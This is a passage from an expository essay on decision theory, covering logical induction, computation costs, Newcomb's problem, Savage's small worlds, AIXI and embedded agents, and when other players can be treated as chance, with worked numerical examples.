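When a sequence of sentences has no useful pattern, the reasoner learns how often its sentences are true. For example, the nth sentence might be "this digit is 7", about a digit so far along in pi that nobody could compute it by day n. (Garrabrant and colleagues choose the position with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast.) Each sentence is either provable or refutable, so its price eventually goes to $1 or $0. But as n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $0.10.

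This assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out a subsequence in which sevens have a different long-run frequency. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy one share each time. Under this assumption, a tenth of the shares would pay $1, for an average gain of 2 cents a share. The trader could limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making more. Likewise, a trader could profit by selling if the price kept rising to 12 cents. Savage's bettor therefore has a good reason for her credence of 1/10, although the theory she was trying to follow requires 0 or 1.

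A logical inductor is also calibrated in the following sense. Suppose a sequence of sentences is easy to list, and each sentence can be proved or refuted. The inductor assigns a probability to the nth sentence on day n, and some of these probabilities are about 80%. If the proportion of true sentences in that group converges, it converges to about 80%.

The proportion doesn't always settle. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block is equivalent to the claim that one remote digit of pi is even, with a different digit for each block. The right price for every sentence is 50 cents. But if a block of a billion turns out to be true, most of the sentences the reasoner has priced at 50 cents will be true, and a later false block could make most of them false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to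 around 50%.

### Changing credences without conditioning

Suppose that on Monday the prices of X, T, and "X and T" are 50, 60, and 30 cents. On Tuesday the deductive process proves T. A Bayesian's credence in X would stay at 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A logical inductor's price for X could be 70 cents, because the traders have had another day to calculate and a new one has joined them. The price could also change on a day when the deductive process proves nothing relevant. It can even rise from 0, which a Bayesian's credence can't do.

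A reasoner can still use conditional prices to suppose that a statement T is true. If we divide the price of "X and T" by the price of T every day, and cap the result at $1, we get a logical inductor for the axioms with T added. The cap is needed because, early on, the reasoner might price "X and T" at 12 cents and T at 1 cent, which would give a conditional credence of 1,200%. But Monday's price for X given T doesn't determine Tuesday's price for X.

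David Lewis's bookmaker could profit only by knowing in advance how a later price would differ. Similarly, an efficient trader that could repeatedly predict rises in a logical inductor's prices could profit by buying first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's price today approaches her own expectation of her price on a later day. For the cook with the glass of water, the two were exactly equal. Her credence that the egg was rotten was 0.2 before the test, and she expected it to become 0.69 with probability 0.26 or 0.03 with probability 0.74, which averages to 0.2.

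Jeffrey's rule for indefinite evidence, such as the colour of a cloth seen by candlelight, is also broader than conditioning. If an experience changes an agent's credences in E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, the rule gives

new P(H) = the sum, over all the E's, of old P(H given E) × new P(E)

For example, suppose the kitchen is dark and the cook is only 90% confident that the egg sank. Her new credence that it is rotten is 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692, or about 0.094. That is just below 0.1, so she should still break the egg into the bowl. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the E's gets a new credence of 1.

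The rule keeps the credence in H given each E fixed, which is a problem for logical learning. A mathematician may realise that a proof of Y would probably lead to a proof of X. She hasn't observed anything, and her credence in Y may be the same as before, but her credence in X given Y has changed, and the rule holds that credence fixed.

Jeffrey used the name "radical probabilism" for the wider view that an agent can learn without becoming certain of anything. In a 2020 LessWrong post called *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski uses this view to explain how a logical inductor can be rational without conditioning. On his account, an agent may revise her credences in ways that no rule fixed in advance, as long as she can't foresee which direction they will move. Lewis's bookmaker then has no rule to exploit. If her present credence always equals the average of the credences she expects to have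 later, she must also expect her credences to converge.

This requirement is weak on its own. It rules out changes that the agent could have predicted, but an agent who ignores every proof and never changes her credences also meets it. The logical induction criterion is much stronger and excludes such an agent, because a trader would profit from her failure to learn.

### No guarantee by any date

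All these theorems are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we could take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. The same is true if we ruin the prices for the first billion days. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether any particular price is sensible today.

We also can't compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a day when the price was outside some margin after that margin's deadline. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limit below $1. No program can determine whether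 every sentence is a theorem, so no program can compute the deadlines.

Mercier and colleagues' complaint about credences that converge at an unknown rate therefore applies here too. The results about patterns reduce the problem, because the reasoner no longer has to wait separately for each sentence. Once she has learned that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2, she is right about all the later inputs, but we can't say when that will happen.

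The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds suitable prices by brute-force search, and it enforces the budgets by checking the truth assignments for every sentence the traders have mentioned. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope it will be useful in the way Solomonoff's ideal predictor has been. Nobody can run that predictor, but its basic method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in statistics.

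Logical induction is still a standard reference on the problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how a reasoner should assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. His example is a program that can't yet prove what another program will do but needs some degree of confidence about it.

### The best guess for a given amount of work

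MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, takes a different approach to fair bets on unproved statements. He proposes fixing a limit on computation, scoring the methods that stay within it by a proper scoring rule, and choosing the one with the best average score over a whole class of questions. He uses a class because, for any single question, a program that simply prints the right answer is quick and perfectly accurate.

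For example, 1,061 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers are prime. A reasoner who does no arithmetic minimises her average squared error by giving each number a credence of 0.118 of being prime, and that error is 0.104. If she can test whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, she should give credence 0 to any number that is. The remaining 2,057 numbers include all the primes, so she should give each of them a credence of 0.516, which reduces her average squared error to 0.057. One of these numbers is 8,633, so her credence that it is prime should be 0.516, although it equals 89 × 97.

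Unlike logical induction, this supports a definite credence after a definite amount of work, but the answer depends on the class of questions. If we had considered 8,633 as a product of two primes chosen by someone setting a puzzle, the best credence would have been very different. MacFie counts this dependence among several reasons why such credences may be subjective. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined that a paper in about 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, but readers would need to agree on which class of questions that number came from.

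MacFie also restricts his account to questions that have a proof or a refutation, because otherwise the bets might never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this restriction by valuing shares in every plausible world.

### Charging for computation

Neither approach specifies how much a reasoner should think. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences but doesn't determine which ones to investigate. MacFie takes the limit on computation as given. He also points out that long-run measures of computing resources don't fit well with utilities. No finite set of questions affects those measures, whereas someone making a decision usually faces one question.

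Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass put the cost into the utilities, in *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2010). Their agent chooses a program instead of an act, and her utility depends on the state of the world, the program's output and the resources it uses. In the simplest case,

EU(program) = the sum, over all inputs, of P(input) × u(output, input, resources used)

Suppose someone offers her $10 for saying correctly whether a random four-digit number is prime. She could always say no. She could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, stop if one of them divides the number, and say yes if none does. Or she could try every prime below 100, which always gives the right answer and takes a little over five divisions on average. These are the expected results, to the nearest ten cents:

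| Program | If a division costs 10 cents | If a division costs 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Always say no | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Try four primes, then guess | $8.70 | $8.30 |
| Try every prime below 100 | $9.50 | $8.40 |

She should do the full calculation if a division costs less than about 22 cents, and otherwise none. Trying four primes is never the best choice, even though it nearly halves her squared error. It raises her chance of a correct answer by less than one percentage point, because the numbers that pass are almost equally likely to be prime or not. So an improvement in accuracy can be worth very little for a particular decision.

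Halpern and Pass use the same idea to explain some apparent biases. For example, people tend to give more weight to the evidence they hear first. That can be reasonable if processing the later evidence would take more effort than it is likely to be worth.

However, working out this table took far more arithmetic than doing the full calculation for one number. An agent who wants to save effort can't begin by comparing every program's expected utility. She would first have to decide whether the comparison is worth making, then whether that decision is worth thinking about, and so on without end.

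In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a single model can represent all the levels of this regress. In that model, the agent's choice is optimal given how she sees her options. This helps economists describe limited agents consistently, but it doesn't give the agent a method for finding the optimal choice, and she would need to think to find one. MacFie mentions the same regress and avoids it by assuming that whoever analyses the methods has no limits of her own.

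### Following the advice that keeps its promises

An agent who faces many similar decisions can learn which ways of choosing work by seeing their results. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer develop this idea in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). In each round, their agent chooses from a finite list of options and estimates the reward she will get. She then learns the reward of the option she chose, but not the rewards the others would have given.

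Hypotheses play the part that traders play in logical induction. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is rational, in this theory, if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her own estimates are on average no higher than the rewards she gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects to get, she tests it again and again, and its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises in total.

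Suppose that in every round she can take either 12 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a new remote digit of pi is 7. Under one hypothesis, she should take the ticket and expect 15 cents. When she tests this, about a tenth of the tickets pay, so she earns 5 cents less than predicted per test on average and can reject the hypothesis. Under another, she should take the 12 cents, and she always gets what it predicts. So she comes to take the 12 cents in nearly every round. If the sure amount were 8 cents, she would come to prefer the ticket. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in general that such an agent learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their average reward.

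One way to construct such an agent is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids for the right to make the decision. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that keep bidding more than the reward run out of money.

The theory avoids the regress because its agent learns from experience and never has to calculate the best option or decide how long to think about it. If a hypothesis that does five divisions before answering earns more than one that guesses, the agent will learn this from the rewards, provided they account for the time spent.

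But learning from experience takes many rounds, and the guarantees again hold only in the long run. The agent must also survive her tests. Watson, with a few seconds left before Moriarty's bomb explodes, can't try out different ways of solving logic problems and keep the one with the best record. He can look at the note because notes and other people's answers have usually helped him before, but he must have learned this from decisions where a mistake would have done less harm.

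## When can a situation be modelled as one agent choosing against chance?

The sixth egg is good or rotten whatever the cook does with it, so she can use the same credence of 0.2 for all three acts. This is act-state independence, meaning that the agent's choice doesn't alter the probabilities of the states. Many decisions lack it even though nobody else is involved. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing adds 10 to her utility and studying subtracts 2.

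| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 2 whether she is going to pass or fail, so it looks as if she shouldn't study. Assigning credences to passing and failing doesn't change this, because if her credence that she will pass is p, studying is worth 10p − 2 and not studying is worth 10p.

But suppose she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. The argument against studying used the same p in both rows, even though studying raises p.

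### Two ways to repair the table

Savage could object that the student has picked the wrong states, since states have to be independent of acts. *Causal Decision Theory* (a lecture handout, *Lecture 3*) makes this reply on his behalf, but adds that his framework has no good way to express the requirement if it means probabilistic independence, because he assigns probabilities only to states and not to acts.

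Jeffrey's solution is to keep the table and let the probabilities differ from row to row:

EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state given act) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

This gives 7 and 3. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that we can then do without states, by listing the possible outcomes and asking how likely each one is given the act. Suppose someone offers you either £10 or a coin toss that pays £20 for heads, and won't toss the coin if you take the £10. It is hard to say what the states are here, but the second option clearly gives you an even chance of £20.

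The other solution is to redefine the states as ways the world might respond to her acts.

| | Pass either way (0.3) | Pass only if she studies (0.6) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each column now has one probability that applies to both rows, and the expected utilities are again 7 and 3. Not studying is no longer better in every column, because it is worse by 8 in the middle one. She should study if the middle column has a probability above 0.2.

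In 1981 David Lewis built a general theory on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. Each one fully describes how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The student needn't know the exact probability of each response. There might be a 0.05 chance that she would pass only if she didn't study, because she would sleep better. If the other three probabilities were 0.25, 0.65 and 0.05, her chance of passing would still be 0.9 if she studied and 0.3 if she didn't, so the acts would still be worth 7 and 3.

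### Newcomb's problem

The two methods agree about the exam only if 0.9 and 0.3 measure the effect of studying. Suppose studying makes no difference to this exam, and the gap exists because well-prepared students are more likely to study. A student who doesn't know how well prepared she is could still have credences of 0.9 and 0.3, and Jeffrey's formula would still favour studying. But she will get the same result whether or not she studies, so studying only makes her worse off by 2.

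Newcomb's problem is a purer case of dependence without causation. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It is like the earlier case of the two transparent boxes, except that the box that may hold $1 million is closed. You can take only the closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty, so your choice now cannot change what is inside.

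Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the expected values for a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Jeffrey's formula gives these values, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, as it would for any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because if q is your credence that the million is already there, the closed box alone is worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth $1,000 more.

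Savage's simple formula can give either answer, depending on which states we choose. If the states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes is better in each. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, taking one box is worth far more. Your act has no causal influence on which of the first two states holds, and it gives no evidence about which of the second two holds. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the two theories differ over which kind of independence states should have, and defenders of each accuse the other side of making the student's mistake.

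The case for taking one box is that, as with the transparent boxes, the people who do so nearly always end up much richer.

Defenders of taking both reply that these people simply had a better choice in front of them. They faced $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while the people who took both faced nothing or $1,000. People who fly business class are also richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. (Someone who takes one box can answer that a passenger already knows her bank balance, whereas her own choice is the best evidence she has about what is in the box.)

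*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also describes a friend who has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the closed one is empty or contains the million. You know her advice before she gives it, so it seems you should take both even if there is no such friend.

Evidential decision theory can also recommend paying to avoid evidence, although Good's theorem implies that free evidence is welcome in ordinary problems. Suppose the predictor will show you what is in the box unless you pay $100,000. Once you saw the contents, even evidential decision theory would tell you to take both boxes. If the predictor is just as reliable about people who look, looking is worth $11,000 by Jeffrey's formula, while paying not to look and then taking one box is worth $890,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's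 *Causal Decision Theory* reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

Less fanciful cases have the same structure. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who believes this, enjoys smoking, and doesn't know whether she has the gene would see smoking as evidence that she is at higher risk of cancer, but not as a cause of it. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that she should stop, which is odd if smoking does no damage.

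Ellery Eells defended the theory against such cases. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, she can notice whether she has the desire. Smoking then tells her nothing more about the gene, so the two theories agree. Eells argued that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, because your beliefs and desires explain both your choice and the prediction. This defence requires you to know your own mind well. It can fail if the predictor understands how you make decisions better than you do, which might happen if the predictor studied your brain yesterday.

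Philosophers haven't settled the question. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, but thinks examples by Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory, and concludes that neither theory gets every case right. As with Omega and the coin, both sides can agree that it would be wise to commit in advance to taking one box, but they disagree about what someone who never had the chance to commit should do.

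The predictor responds to how you think rather than to what you do. The state of the egg depends on neither, and the exam result depends only on the studying.

### Small worlds

Any table leaves out most of the world, and it can leave out something that matters, as the student's first table left out whether studying would make a difference. Savage's small worlds are simplified models of this kind, made by ignoring some distinctions between the states of a larger world. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of her small world. In the world of all twelve eggs, it covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs among the other eleven.

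Savage thought that using the larger world did no harm in principle, but a badly chosen smaller one can make a decision impossible. Lewis observed that if we sort possibilities only by how good their outcomes are, every act has the same expected utility, because the table no longer shows what the acts do.

Savage used two proverbs to discuss the size of the world, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, since it treats a whole plan as one decision. If the omelet is ruined, the cook may have toast or take the family to a restaurant, so "break into bowl" should be several acts, one for each fallback. Taken to its extreme, this would mean choosing a policy today for the rest of your life, in full detail. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was far too complicated to plan this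 way.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore concludes that Bayesian decision theory applies only to small worlds. He compares people who use it everywhere to people who assume the Earth is flat. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to much more.

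Binmore's argument depends on where priors come from. On his reading of Savage, a person should imagine every course that the evidence might take and ask what she would believe at the end of each. Her first answers will probably be inconsistent, so she revises them until they are consistent, giving more weight to those she trusts most. Only then can she find a single prior that produces all of them by conditioning. Conditioning is just a way to avoid remembering all the answers. Savage similarly changed his own choices between some gambles, which the economist Maurice Allais had put to him in Paris, when he found that they broke his axioms.

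In a large world nobody can finish this process. Binmore's examples of what people fail to foresee include the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the discovery that velocities close to the speed of light don't add up in the ordinary way, a possibility Newton had no reason to consider. When something like this happens, a person should rethink her view of the subject, and she may reasonably end up with credences that conditioning wouldn't have given her.

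Binmore's warning seems right, but Savage's text doesn't draw as sharp a boundary as Binmore suggests. Right after calling the extreme version of "Look before you leap" preposterous, Savage argues that the principle is still the proper subject for his theory. Binmore also accepts Bayesian statistics when similar priors have worked well in similar problems, even though a statistician in that position is relying on a track record and has not imagined every possible future. He offers no general test for when a world is small enough, though he calls for a classification of large worlds so that we could match theories to them.

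### When every hypothesis is false

Theorems about Bayesian learning usually assume realizability, which means that the agent gives the true process positive probability. Binmore notes, for example, that the standard guarantee of convergence to the truth requires a finite list of states, all with positive prior probability.

The program that considered three hypotheses about a coin, with chances of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, can go wrong if the true chance is not among them. Suppose the chance is 0.9, and 100 tosses give 90 heads. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.5 by 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6. After 100 tosses the odds are more than 80 billion to 1 in favour of 0.7. The program is practically certain of a false hypothesis, and further tosses will tend to make it more certain. If it sets prices for bets, it will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails,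 which is worth 10 cents on average.

A person looking at the record would be suspicious, because if the 0.7 hypothesis were true, the probability of 90 or more heads would be less than two in a million. Conditioning doesn't use this fact, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, and 0.7 fits the record far better than the other two. In general, if observations are independent and the list is finite, credence concentrates on the hypothesis that gives the observations the highest average log probability, which statisticians describe as the closest to the truth.

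Two false hypotheses may also be equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as its probability of heads, and starts with equal credence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and every tail divides them by 7/3. After 55 heads and 45 tails, which is not an unusual result for a fair coin, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7. If tails later lead by ten, the odds will be about 4,800 to 1 for 0.3. The lead will keep switching between heads and tails as the tosses continue, so the agent will be almost certain of one false hypothesis, then the other, without ever settling on either.

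Including the true chance, 0.9, among the hypotheses makes a large difference even if its prior is tiny. If the program had started with a credence of 0.001 in that hypothesis and divided the rest equally among the other three, the same 100 tosses would have raised that credence to about 0.997.

This doesn't help when nobody has thought of the true hypothesis. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of general relativity, which no nineteenth-century physicist considered. If a physicist's credences in the theories she knows already add up to 1, a new theory can only get a credence of 0, which conditioning can't raise.

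The agent could reserve some credence for "none of the above". But to condition on an experiment's result, she needs to know how probable that result would be if none of her theories were true, and it is hard to see how she could. Romanovskiy argues that she shouldn't give this option a prior, or give the evidence a definite probability conditional on it. He prefers a proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn that leaves both probabilities indefinite, but he finds no good argument that she must always include the option.

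When a new theory appears, a natural rule is to reduce the credences in the old ones while keeping their ratios the same. Romanovskiy thinks this rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, has exceptions. The rule also doesn't determine how much credence the new theory should get.

### An agent with every computable hypothesis

One way to avoid leaving out the truth is to include every hypothesis that a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter did this in AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that acts in an unknown environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI chooses its next action as follows:

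1. List every program that could be the environment, meaning every program that takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards.
2. Give each program a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight.
3. Discard every program that would have produced something different from what the agent has observed so far.
4. Find the plan for future actions with the highest average total reward over the remaining programs, and take its first action.

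Solomonoff's predictor uses similar weights, and AIXI adds the choice of actions. AIXI faces a one-person decision problem in which it is uncertain only about which of all possible programs it is facing, and everything else follows by logic. Because its plans cover what it would do after each observation, it will experiment when the information is worth more than what it gives up to get it. Demski and Garrabrant report that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment.

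No computer can run AIXI, because deciding which programs to discard requires knowing whether each one will ever produce its next output, and no general method can determine that. AIXI is therefore not among its own hypotheses, and its guarantees apply to a world that contains nothing as powerful as itself.

Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent is part of its world. They call AIXI dualistic because it sits outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it, like Alexei playing his video game. They contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she tries to influence. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold even one fully detailed and accurate hypothesis about it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can change or damage her mind. The world may also contain copies of her, whose choices will match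 hers.

Emmy's choice is also a fact about the world that she could predict. Jeffrey's formula divides by P(act), so it is undefined for an act that she is certain she won't perform. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts while she is deliberating. Joyce replied that she may, although we can't measure those probabilities by offering her bets, since a bet on what she will do gives her a new reason to do it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists as an advantage of Jeffrey's approach that acts, states and beliefs about oneself are all the same kind of proposition, so the agent doesn't have to be modelled as separate from the world.

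Demski and Garrabrant show that self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose $5 over $10. Their agent is a program that has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.

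So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove this about a sentence, we can prove the sentence. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

This problem affects one way of predicting an act's consequences, and an agent that reasoned about causes need not make the same mistake. But it shows how much we assume when we fill in every row of a decision table, including the rows for acts the agent won't choose.

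The cook is as much a part of the world as Emmy, but she can safely ignore this fact because nothing in the egg depends on what she is thinking. She also doesn't need a detailed model of the universe. "The egg is rotten" is a hypothesis simple enough for her to hold in mind, and it may be exactly true. An agent smaller than her world can therefore still have realizability in a small world, provided that her probabilities for what she will observe there are also about right.

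### Conditions for leaving everyone else out

We can now state what the omelet problem takes for granted. It makes sense to treat a situation as one agent choosing against chance if three conditions hold:

1. The world responds to what the agent does, and not to what she believes, how she reasons or what she would have done in other circumstances.
2. Each act has stable probabilities for the possible responses. They are the same before and after she decides how to use them.
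3. Her hypotheses about those probabilities include the truth, or come close enough that the difference wouldn't change her choice.

The exam meets the first condition once we describe it properly. Newcomb's predictor violates it by responding to how you reason, and Omega by responding to what you would have done if the coin had landed tails. A patient's body also violates it if her confidence helps her recover. None of the conditions requires the agent to be alone, so a situation with millions of people can meet them, though one with two people can fail.

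**A small buyer in a large market.** Suppose the cook needs a dozen eggs by the weekend. She can pay $3 today or wait until Friday, when she expects a price of $2.40 with probability 0.6 or $3.60 with probability 0.4. Waiting costs $2.88 on average, so she should wait. Farmers, shops and other shoppers determine the price, and many of them try to guess what the others will do, but none tries to guess what she will do. If people buy ten million dozen eggs a week, and a 1% rise in demand raises the price by 1%, her purchase adds three ten-millionths of a dollar to the price, so she can treat the price as a chance event that her choice doesn't affect.

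A supermarket chain that buys a fifth of all the eggs can't do this, because its orders move the price and its suppliers plan around its habits. The cook's model is most likely to fail on the third condition. If her two possible prices come from ordinary weeks, she will be unprepared for an outbreak of bird flu that raises the price to $9.

Suppose a driver is choosing between a highway, which takes 30 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and a back road, which always takes 40. If her credence in a jam is 0.25, the highway takes 37.5 minutes on average, so she should use it. She should switch to the back road if that credence is above 1/3. Her choice can be modelled as one against chance because her car is one of several thousand and has almost no effect on the traffic.

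The second condition is harder to meet. If other drivers choose out of habit, and accidents and rain cause the jams, last year's records are a good guide. But suppose most drivers follow an app that recommends the highway on half of all mornings. So many people take the advice that the highway jams on half of the mornings when it is recommended, and it never jams on the others. It is still jammed a quarter of the time overall, but that figure is now misleading. The highway takes 45 minutes on average when the app recommends it and 30 minutes when it doesn't, so the back road is better on mornings when the app recommends the highway.

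A driver who records the app's advice along with the jams can find a stable pattern and save time. This works only while few other drivers do the same. If thousands started avoiding the highway whenever the app recommended it, her records would be out of date.

Some decisions in poker depend only on chance. Suppose a player needs one more spade to win, with one card to come. Her opponent has bet all his money and has accidentally shown his hand, so she can see eight of the 52 cards. Nine of the remaining 44 are spades, and the chance of drawing one doesn't depend on how she plays. If calling costs $20 and could win her $100, calling gains her an average of (9/44) × $100 − (35/44) × $20, or about $4.50, so she should call.

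Now suppose his cards are hidden, the pot is $100, and he bets another $100. She can beat him only if he is bluffing. Calling costs $100 and could win her $200, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a bluff is above 1/3. According to her records, he bluffs on a fifth of such bets, so she decides to fold every time.

When he notices, he can bluff every time and take the pot. The figure of one in five described how he played against someone who sometimes called, and it stopped being true when she acted on it. A longer list of states wouldn't solve this. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition, since the rules fix the cards and the possible moves, but the game still isn't a one-person problem if the other player adapts to her.

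If she were playing a single hand against a stranger, he couldn't exploit her habits because he wouldn't know them. She could assign a credence to his bluffing and choose by expected utility, as the cook does. But to arrive at that credence, she would have to consider how he expects a stranger to respond to his $100 bet.

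## Can other agents be treated as part of nature?

The poker player facing a stranger's $100 bet needs a credence that he is bluffing, and she should call whenever it is above 1/3. On one view, every game is a decision of this kind, in which some of the uncertain facts are other people's choices. Critics reply that this view omits what distinguishes games from other decisions.

### Other people as uncertain events

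In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that the general theory of decision needs no changes when people's choices depend on one another. Other people's behaviour is as much a part of the outside world as anything else, so their possible acts belong among the states in Savage's tables. A poker player's table needs one column for her opponent bluffing and one for her opponent holding a strong hand, and she assigns a credence to each.

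Kadane and Larkey took a similar view in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes their remark that, in a game played once, a player can ignore all her opinions except the one about what her opponent will do. It also quotes Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other people's acts are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". For Stalnaker, other people's preferences and rationality matter only as evidence about how they will act.

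This leaves open where the credences come from. As Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), Kadane and Larkey held that no Bayesian standard prescribes them. Whether the stranger is rational, and whether he thinks the player is, are empirical questions.

The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores information. Players often know that they are rational and expect each other to be, and game theorists work out what follows from that. Their best-known answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only her own. In the poker hand, the stranger's equilibrium strategy is to make a third of his bets bluffs, and hers is to call half the time. If he bluffed less often, she should always fold, and he could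 then bluff every time. If he bluffed more often, she should always call, and he should then stop bluffing.

Harsanyi can therefore offer her a credence of 1/3 without any records of past hands. But at exactly 1/3, calling and folding are equally good, and if she has reason to think strangers usually bluff less, she should fold. Expecting the other player to be rational may also leave more than one rational choice. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ann and Bob each earn 1 if she goes up and he goes left, or if she goes down and he goes right, and nothing otherwise. Either choice is rational for Ann if she expects Bob to make the matching one. Harsanyi's information is useful, but Kadane and Larkey can accept it as one more piece of evidence.

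The economist Marco Mariotti raised a different difficulty in 1995. Savage derives credences from preferences among all possible acts, including acts that nobody is offering. This causes no problem with the egg, which stays the same whatever bets we offer the cook. But in the poker hand, Savage needs the player's preferences about options such as winning $200 if the stranger is bluffing and losing nothing if he isn't. If she had that option, she would always take it, and a stranger who knew this would never bluff. Her preferences about it therefore reflect what she would expect in a different game.

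A Bayesian can answer that she should imagine making the bet in secret, so that the stranger still plays the original game. That works for a private side bet with a friend, but it fits less well with game theory's usual assumption that all the players know one another's options and payoffs. She can still have a credence about a bluff, though Mariotti's objection weakens Savage's argument that her preferences determine exactly one.

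### Two players who always match

Spohn proposed that players get their probabilities by Bayesian learning as they play. Such learning can fail badly, even when the players want the same thing.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. Each earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they match. Each assumes that the other is a random process that chooses A with the same unknown probability in every round. Each starts with a weight of 1 on A and √2 (about 1.41) on B, and after every round adds 1 to the weight of whichever option the other chose. A player's credence that the other will choose A next is the weight on A divided by the total weight.

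This is ordinary conditioning, starting from a particular prior over the unknown probability. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, notes that choosing the best response to such beliefs is equivalent to a learning rule called fictitious play.

| Round | Weights on A and B | What each expects the other to choose | What both choose | What each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1.41 | B, with credence 0.586 | A | 0 |
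| 2 | 2 and 1.41 | A, with credence 0.586 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 2.41 | B, with credence 0.547 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 2.41 | A, with credence 0.554 | B | 0 |
| 101 | 51 and 51.41 | B, with credence 0.502 | A | 0 |

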